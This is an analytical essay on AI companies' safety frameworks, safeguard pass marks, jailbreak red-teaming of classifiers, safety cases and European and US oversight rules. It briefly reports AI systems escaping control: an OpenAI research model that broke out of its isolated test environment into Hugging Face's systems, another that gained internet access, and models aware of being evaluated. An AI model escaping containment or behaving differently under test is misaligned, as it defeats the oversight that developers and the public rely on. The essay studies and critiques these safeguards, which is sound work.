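Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to describe the dangers, the evidence about the models and the safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

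The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The company also publishes safety goals with target dates and grades itself on them, though it says they are not hard commitments. One goal, from February 2026, included its own test. Anthropic would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers, and compare the findings with those of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting jailbreaks. In October it reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions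 and three generations of classifiers. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

That is a clear result on a question fixed in advance, but the criterion was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic judged whether it was met. The result also shows only that the company has become better at attacking its classifiers, not how often the classifiers stop an attack.

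Anthropic had less success with other goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps each goal's original wording, so readers can see what changed. The company moved one security deadline from May to September, then counted the goal as broadly achieved although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. It retired a goal on making its models follow their published principles after admitting that it had tested its own arguments less extensively than intended. A review of training data under the same goal had found nothing that existing checks missed, so the company stopped running it routinely.

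External review is required only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and has redactions that stop readers from assessing its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although the trust can also request a review. Some reviews have been voluntary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. It has since given some METR staff much deeper access.

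### Thresholds that kept changing

Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to be the latest. It is the ninth version in less than three years.

| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments and a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An overall case in place of capability tests specified in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds, and no promise to define the next level's tests early |
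| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower standard for protection against insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied pause; risk reports and public goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust to request external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; redactions disclosed |

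The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers, so version 3.1 specified the speed of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some overall measure, doubling the speed means two ninefold improvements in a year, or an 81-fold improvement.

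In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a constant overall rate of progress does not meet this part of the threshold, even if AI is responsible for much of that progress. For example, if progress without AI's help would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI brings it back to ninefold, this part is not met. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and here the slowdown and AI's contribution may continue to cancel out.

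The change to the weapons threshold had a more immediate effect. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts to meet the threshold, although the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their consequences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August risk report says that Anthropic's models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it when its models may have been close to meeting the old threshold.

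The blogger thezvi (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) now expects AI companies to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in a way they consider harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. The blogger praises Anthropic for disclosing much that it could have withheld, but argues that commitments are only useful if companies sometimes honour them when they would rather not.

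Outsiders cannot determine whether Anthropic is applying its current thresholds correctly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

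### Filters that were switched off

In Anthropic's worst known safeguard failure, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The cause was a setting meant for internal use, not an ambiguous threshold. The setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewing the traffic required going back to the raw transcripts.

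Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and staff read the most suspicious ones that did not come from its testing exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic's February risk report had not covered these platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

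No challenge to the classifiers could have caught this, because the challengers attacked a system with the classifiers on. An acceptance test would have needed a list of every route to the model and a check on each, such as sending a known forbidden question and seeing whether the filter blocked it. Each check takes minutes and has an unambiguous result.

The measurement problems that led Anthropic to abandon its gate mostly concern capability. Nobody knows exactly how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous, and laboratory studies are slow. Testing a classifier is much easier. Anthropic's automated system can attack one in a day or two, so the results are available well before the next model is. The objection that a company cannot meet the highest standards alone concerns which safeguards to require. The company can still test the ones it has.

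Anthropic promises that its classifiers will remain "at least as robust" as the first ones, which is the beginning of a pass mark, but it does not say how it will measure this. It could keep the original classifiers as a fixed reference, as the FDA recommends for medical software. After announcing how much worse a new version may do and still pass, it could attack both versions with the same methods on fresh questions. Outsiders could then tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise, though a pass would not guarantee safety against future attackers, which Anthropic rightly says it cannot promise.

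## The British proposal: deriving the pass mark from a model of harm

Anthropic could compare a new classifier with an old one, but that leaves open how good the old one had to be. xAI picked a round number without explaining it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and several collaborators worked out an alternative that starts with how much extra harm is acceptable and calculates from that how hard a safeguard must be to get around.

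### Five steps

The AI Security Institute had already published general advice for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep attackers from getting an account, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
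3. Collect evidence, such as red-teaming and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

A developer who follows these steps still has to decide how much evidence is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute frames this as choosing which measurements to use and working out what threshold on them corresponds to a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give one possible answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

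### Measuring an attacker's effort

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and patches known weaknesses every 24 hours.

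Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected assistant, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected assistant would be. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. A red-teamer might spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then get every remaining answer within minutes.

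The developer measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds time to their score. A different team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested.

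### From hours to harm

In this model, safeguards reduce harm by using up attackers' time, so that more of them give up. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with the unprotected assistant. The red-team results then give the curve for the protected assistant:

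p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, so r/Q is the number of days r requests take without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. An attacker with r answers has the same chance of success whether or not the assistant is protected, but takes longer to get those answers if it is. The developer calculates the harm with the protected assistant, subtracts the harm that would happen without it, and releases the assistant only if the difference is below a fixed limit.

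### A worked example

This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 people a year start trying to make a weapon, and half of those still trying give up every 30 days. The work takes 180 days without AI and 120 days with the unprotected assistant. Of those who finish the work, 5% succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people on average.

Without the assistant, one person in 64 persists for the necessary 180 days, which leads to about 16 expected deaths a year. With the unprotected assistant, only 120 days are needed and one person in 16 persists that long, which raises expected deaths to about 63 a year. The unprotected assistant therefore adds about 47 expected deaths a year.

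Now suppose the limit is ten extra deaths a year. To stay within it, no more than 2.6% of the people who start can finish, and the share still trying falls to that level after about 159 days. The pass mark for the red-team test is therefore that the safeguards add at least 39 days to the 120. For a novice who needs 60 answers and works eight hours a day, that is about five hours of evasion per answer.

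A test that stops each red-teamer after 20 hours, as the filter plan does, could not establish this directly, because 39 days is about 310 working hours. The developer would have to test for longer or extrapolate from the curves.

An average of 39 days would not be enough either. If half the attackers needed 10 days to evade the safeguards and the other half needed 68, the average would be 39, but the assistant would add about 16 deaths a year. The faster half would lose so little time that many of them would finish. The developer therefore has to put the whole spread of times into the model, as Clymer and colleagues do.

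### How far the pass mark moves

Changing one assumption in the example at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Delay the safeguards must add |
|---|---|
| None | 39 days |
| 200 people a year start, instead of 20 | 57 days |
| Two people a year start | None: the unprotected assistant passes |
| Half give up every 20 days, instead of every 30 | 8 days |
| Half give up every 60 days | 53 days |
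| The unprotected assistant cuts the work to 60 days, instead of 120 | 99 days |

Nobody has good data on how many people would try to make such a weapon or how long they would persist, and reasonable guesses could easily differ by a factor of ten. Clymer and colleagues call their harm model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Their example relies on expert judgement alone to show that the model's inputs are cautious enough. They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption cautious risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

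However, the pass mark has a ceiling, which is the time the unprotected assistant saves an attacker. In the original example, this is 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes at least that long, the assistant is no help, however many attackers there are and however much damage they would do. A developer that distrusts the harm estimates could use this ceiling as its pass mark, and would then need to know only the time saved. That time is hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its slow and inconclusive laboratory trial, and each day of error moves the ceiling by a day.

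The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. If an easily available assistant encouraged more people to try, the calculation would understate the harm.

The harm a model adds also depends on what other companies release. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each of several models. Some safeguards held up well while testers broke others quickly and cheaply, so an attacker blocked by one model could try another. In the invented example, if a rival's unprotected model already cut the work to 120 days, a second one would add no harm and would pass without any safeguards. Two careless companies could then each cite the other's model to justify having no safeguards. To prevent this, the limit could apply to the harm compared with a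 world in which neither model existed.

### Whether paid testers resemble attackers

The calculation's accuracy depends on the red team's times. If the testers are less capable or less motivated than real attackers, the safeguards will seem to delay attackers longer than they do.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers stronger than a typical novice. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards and pays them a bonus for success. It drops those who do much worse than the rest and doesn't allow any tester to own shares in the company. Testers can start with the easiest requests, see their score after each answer and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer may not train the safeguards on the testers' requests, except through its normal patching.

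Testers cannot do everything that criminals can. For example, they cannot legally use a stolen identity to open an account, so experts have to estimate how much time that would save.

A large crowd can also find jailbreaks that a small team misses, even if the crowd is less skilled on average. In Anthropic's public challenge, one of 339 participants found a clear universal jailbreak. If each member of a ten-person team had the same chance, the team would have a 97% chance of finding none. Once someone publishes such a jailbreak, every novice can use it.

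The example also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Clymer and colleagues argued in May 2025 that models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and were unlikely to want to help novices cause such harm. The claim about faking needs new evidence, given the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s findings on evaluation awareness.

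### Acting on new attacks after release

The pass mark applies for as long as the product is on sale. Because the public will discover new attacks, the developer keeps the red team working after release and recalculates the risk as results come in. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how a developer could check such a figure. They simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Attackers still needed time to finish their work, so the risk did not jump immediately. With the chosen inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who responded within one month would have been in time.

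This works only for slow harms. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Safety cases and pass marks

The whole argument, including the calculation, is a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

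A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence. In the British example, the claim that the assistant adds no more than the permitted risk depends on several others: that novices following one route are the only serious danger, that the requests cover that route, that the testers are more capable than the attackers, and that the developer will respond within a month.

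A safety case can reveal problems that a single score would hide. Hours of red-teaming don't help if the filter is off on some platforms where people use the model, as Anthropic's was for its contractors. A developer that had to defend the claim that its safeguards were running everywhere might have checked whether they were. A safety case can also take account of doubts that nobody has yet turned into a test, such as those OpenAI's testers had before the GPT-4o update.

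But the same flexibility lets a developer adjust its assumptions until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose the company in the worked example assumes that 200 people a year will try to make a weapon, which gives a pass mark of 57 days, and its testers then get through in 45. Someone at the company argues that 20 people is a more realistic guess. The pass mark falls to 39 days, and the assistant passes. Both guesses are defensible, and the person suggesting the change may be sincere, but nobody would have reopened the question if the testers had taken 60 days.

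The two approaches work better together. Before testing, the developer would register the limit on harm, the formula, its inputs, the rules for the red team and the resulting pass mark. Reviewers would still judge questions that the calculation cannot settle, such as whether it omits a route to harm. They could block a release after a pass, but not overturn a fail. If the developer came to think an input was wrong, it would register a new version with its reasons and repeat the test with new testers. This would sometimes delay a safe product, but the developer could no longer adjust the assumptions to fit a result it already had.

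### OpenAI's missing thresholds

OpenAI promised part of this in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company identifies how a model could cause severe harm, selects safeguards against each route, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what "efficacy threshold" it must reach. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

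The framework gives none of these thresholds. It lists "potential" tests, including how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and whether testers can open several accounts without detection. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rightly objects that the list sets no standard of evidence. Some of the tests would still suit the British model well, because they measure an attacker's effort.

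OpenAI had dropped the simpler method of rerunning its tests of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards on, calling it flawed. A model that refuses the test questions would get a reassuringly low score even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals.

The framework also leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, who appoint the advisory group and can act without it, though the board can overrule them. They may lower the required safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would at least stop two companies from indefinitely using each other's weak safeguards to justify their own.

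The framework had a stricter rule for the most dangerous models, which OpenAI calls Critical, requiring the company to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. In July, a research model had also escaped its isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the company had admitted that its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them.

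On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards the model required. OpenAI had left these requirements open in 2025 and published them when it already had a model that needed them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the company fitted the requirements to what it could do.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

Later that month, another model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any further large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as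 those in aviation or nuclear power.

The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI plans to check these documents. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

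The dissenting report directly counters one-sided reasoning, though its author works for the company whose plans it may delay. The automatic pause is closer to a pre-registered rule, because the company decides in advance what an alert will trigger and nobody has to argue for stopping.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to the whole life of a model. A detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next:

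| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The model's own training, classifiers and investigation of suspicious use |

If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than testing it only before public release, because once staff are using it, it can already reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. But the account gives no numerical pass mark for either review, so SaferAI's objection still applies.

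It does include one figure that OpenAI could turn into a pass mark: the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, monitoring detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A 35-second limit that starts with the order would not have covered most of that delay. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when it detects internet access. It could set a limit on the time from the breach to the halt, and have a red team test it without warning the staff on duty.

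## European rules and outside assessors: who sets the criteria and who checks

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own criteria for releasing a model and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, requires some companies to set thresholds before they test. It leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies and, in most cases, lets them check their own compliance.

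### Thresholds set before the test

Article 9 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 9*) covers high-risk AI systems. These include many systems for education, law enforcement and public services, and some that form part of regulated products such as MRI scanners. Under paragraph 8, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must test it before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For a skin cancer app, the threshold might be detecting at least 95% of melanomas.

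This comes close to a pre-registered acceptance test, but the article does not require the provider to publish the threshold or file it with anyone beforehand. A provider could find during development that its app detects 91% of melanomas, set the threshold at 90%, and then run the official test. A regulator could still object that 90% was too low for the purpose, but the Act contains no number to support that objection.

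Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain why such a number would be hard to write. They discuss a related rule, Article 15, which demands an "appropriate level of accuracy", using the example of an app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma. If 20 people in 10,000 have the disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cancers. The right threshold also depends on the app's role. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check should do better than the dermatologist, while a lower standard may be enough for one that helps family doctors decide whom to refer. The researchers conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses.

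European standards bodies are meant to fill in the details, and the law presumes that a company following their official standards complies. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe procedures and leave providers to set acceptable error rates.

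### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The chemical-weapons filter in the invented test plan would normally fall outside Article 9, because it protects a general-purpose model. Separate rules in the Act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice from July 2025.

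Companies that sign the code must write down what level of risk they will accept and why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one not yet reached, and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that emerge after testing, abilities that the tests miss, and ways around the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at 50% correct answers on a test of laboratory skills, a company might act as soon as a model reaches 40%. A company may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable.

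A company can base its tiers on what the model can do, so it could have a number for the model's knowledge of chemistry and none for how well the filter must work. The public may not see the numbers either. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce risk. xAI's framework of June 2026, for example, contains no such numbers.

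| | Article 9(8) | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who chooses the numbers | The provider | The company that signs |
| What is binding | The duty to test against thresholds set beforehand | The Act's duties on systemic risk, which a company may also meet without the code |
| Who checks | Usually the provider, but an outside body for some systems; national authorities after release | The company, then the AI Office |
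| Dates | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Duties since 2 August 2025 and enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, set the dates for Article 9 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Following the code also gives a company less legal protection than following a standard. According to the European Parliament timeline, only official standards create a presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

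### State law in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also leaves the criteria to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Large developers must publish a framework, and California can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines make companies' promises more credible, but they also give companies a financial reason to avoid numerical limits like xAI's, since a vague promise is harder to break. Ziosi and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

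### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

SaferAI, an organisation that advocates stricter risk management, has examined how much the companies commit to in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, with equal weight for each of the four areas. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

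Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 51%.

These percentages measure only what the frameworks promise, not how safe the companies are. A company could therefore gain points for a threshold set far too high, or lose them for good work it had not written down. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. The survey also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

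The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. An outside assessor who chooses the criteria has some of the same freedom to influence the result as a company that chooses its own.

The findings on safeguards depend less on the weighting. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse meet their own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42 described having outsiders verify that those safeguards were sufficient, and both made this optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

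xAI's framework of August 2025 set a measurable threshold for these safeguards, a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted queries answered. Anyone with the queries could have measured it. Stelling and colleagues refer to this framework, so their claim that no company set a measurable threshold, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed, is too strong.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot examine

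Outsiders need the same requests and scoring guide to repeat a safety test exactly. For a chemical weapons test, these would amount to a list of useful questions with notes on the correct answers. Publishing them could help somebody make a weapon, but if the company keeps them secret, readers have to take its word for the result.

In their NeurIPS proposal of May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a compromise that would limit authors' claims more tightly when outsiders can examine less.

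| Disclosure | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Requests, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
| Controlled | The same material in confidence to independent reviewers, and a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background information, but not that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate |

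Their invented example shows how one paper could fall under all three. The paper reports that safety training raised a model's refusals on a public set of dangerous requests from 71% to 94%, a result anyone can check by rerunning the test. It also reports that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret requests, which a panel examines in confidence. Finally, it reports that 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents. Nobody outside can check this last claim, so it is not allowed as a justification for a release.

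The imaginary panel accepts the claim about the secret requests, with reservations. The AI judge had disagreed with human scorers on about 8% of a sample, and the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the result with the threshold. If the result was close to the threshold, this could have changed the answer. The panel has no rule for how large such an error may be. The authors must also show the panel their threshold and explain it, but the proposal does not require them to prove that they set it before seeing the results. The proposal could stop a company from citing evidence that nobody may see, but the company could still choose a threshold that suits its results.

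Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as an example of the problem. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research group, published evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this disclosure the most cooperative currently available.

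They do not say how their own rules would treat the release, but each claim would need a separate answer. The British institute could vouch for the results of its own tests of the model's hacking abilities, but those results would not verify an argument in a redacted section. If independent experts had read such a section in full and published their opinion of it, Anthropic could have drawn a qualified conclusion from it. Otherwise, the company could have said that its staff judged the risk to be low, but not that the evidence showed it.

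NeurIPS could not have enforced any of this, because Anthropic published the material itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility that peer review gives. That may be true of research papers, but a company can announce a release without publishing a paper. Somebody else, such as a regulator or the companies' customers, would have to run a claim gate for such announcements.

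### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, outsiders gained much closer access to AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

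The US government is using a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the December 2026 Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Check | Access | Right to publish | Criterion fixed in advance |
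|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | No pass mark in the reported terms |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each one | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No pass mark in the reported terms |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Unclear in early December | Unclear in early December | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

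Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The METR staff may see as much as a bank examiner does, but an examiner works for an authority that can enforce written rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold. METR can only report what it finds. In its review of automated research, METR applied a threshold that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could disagree with METR's reading without consequences.

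Under the accord, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Standards for internal controls also tend to concern procedures, such as who must approve a release, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedure even if its filter does not work.

Embedded assessors could still make a pre-registered test easier to trust. A company could give its plan and secret requests to METR before testing and publish a digital fingerprint of both. METR could watch the test, compare the result with the pass mark and publish the verdict. Readers could not repeat the test, but they would not have to rely on the company's word that the pass mark was set beforehand.

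### Whether the science is ready

Part of the SaferAI survey supports the common objection that researchers do not yet know enough to set pass marks. Even a company that matched its best rivals on every criterion would score only 28% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, but it would score 75% on governance, which includes outside audits. The median governance score is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow good governance from other industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing AI risk.

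This is a reason to begin with outside checks and with safeguards that are easy to test. It is a weaker argument against Article 9(8), which requires a provider to choose a threshold but lets it choose one that current methods can measure. How useful that requirement is, though, depends on how well someone reviews the provider's reasons. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that compliance could become superficial if nobody examines the choices behind the threshold.

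### Whether the assessors are independent

Assessors who rely on a company for access have a reason to avoid offending it. Qualified assessors are also scarce, and many of them have worked for the companies or know people there. METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

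Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules to keep their panel independent. Academic members could not have received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years, and anyone who had written a paper in the previous five years with the authors being reviewed would have to step aside. The conference would choose which institution hosted each review, so that authors could not look for a lenient one. These rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. The panel would start with at most five papers a year, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work.

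Legal rights of access would address the dependence more directly. The European code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is available to them. The evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, and the company may not retaliate if they act in good faith. The AI Office has stronger powers over AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the 2026 amendments, it can enter premises, order a company to provide access and explanations, and appoint its own outside auditors without the company's invitation.

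### Whether the law would freeze poor tests

A test written into law may outlast its usefulness. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. If California had copied xAI's limit on dishonesty into SB 53, every developer might now have to pass a test that mostly measures how well a model follows instructions.

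Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a threshold without specifying one, as the AI Act does, and leaving the details to documents that are easier to change. Under the European code, companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and record the reason for each change. Changes can make the tests better or weaker, so somebody has to read the reasons. Official standards are harder to keep current. Europe's standards bodies have spent more than three years on their first set for high-risk AI, and most of it is unfinished.
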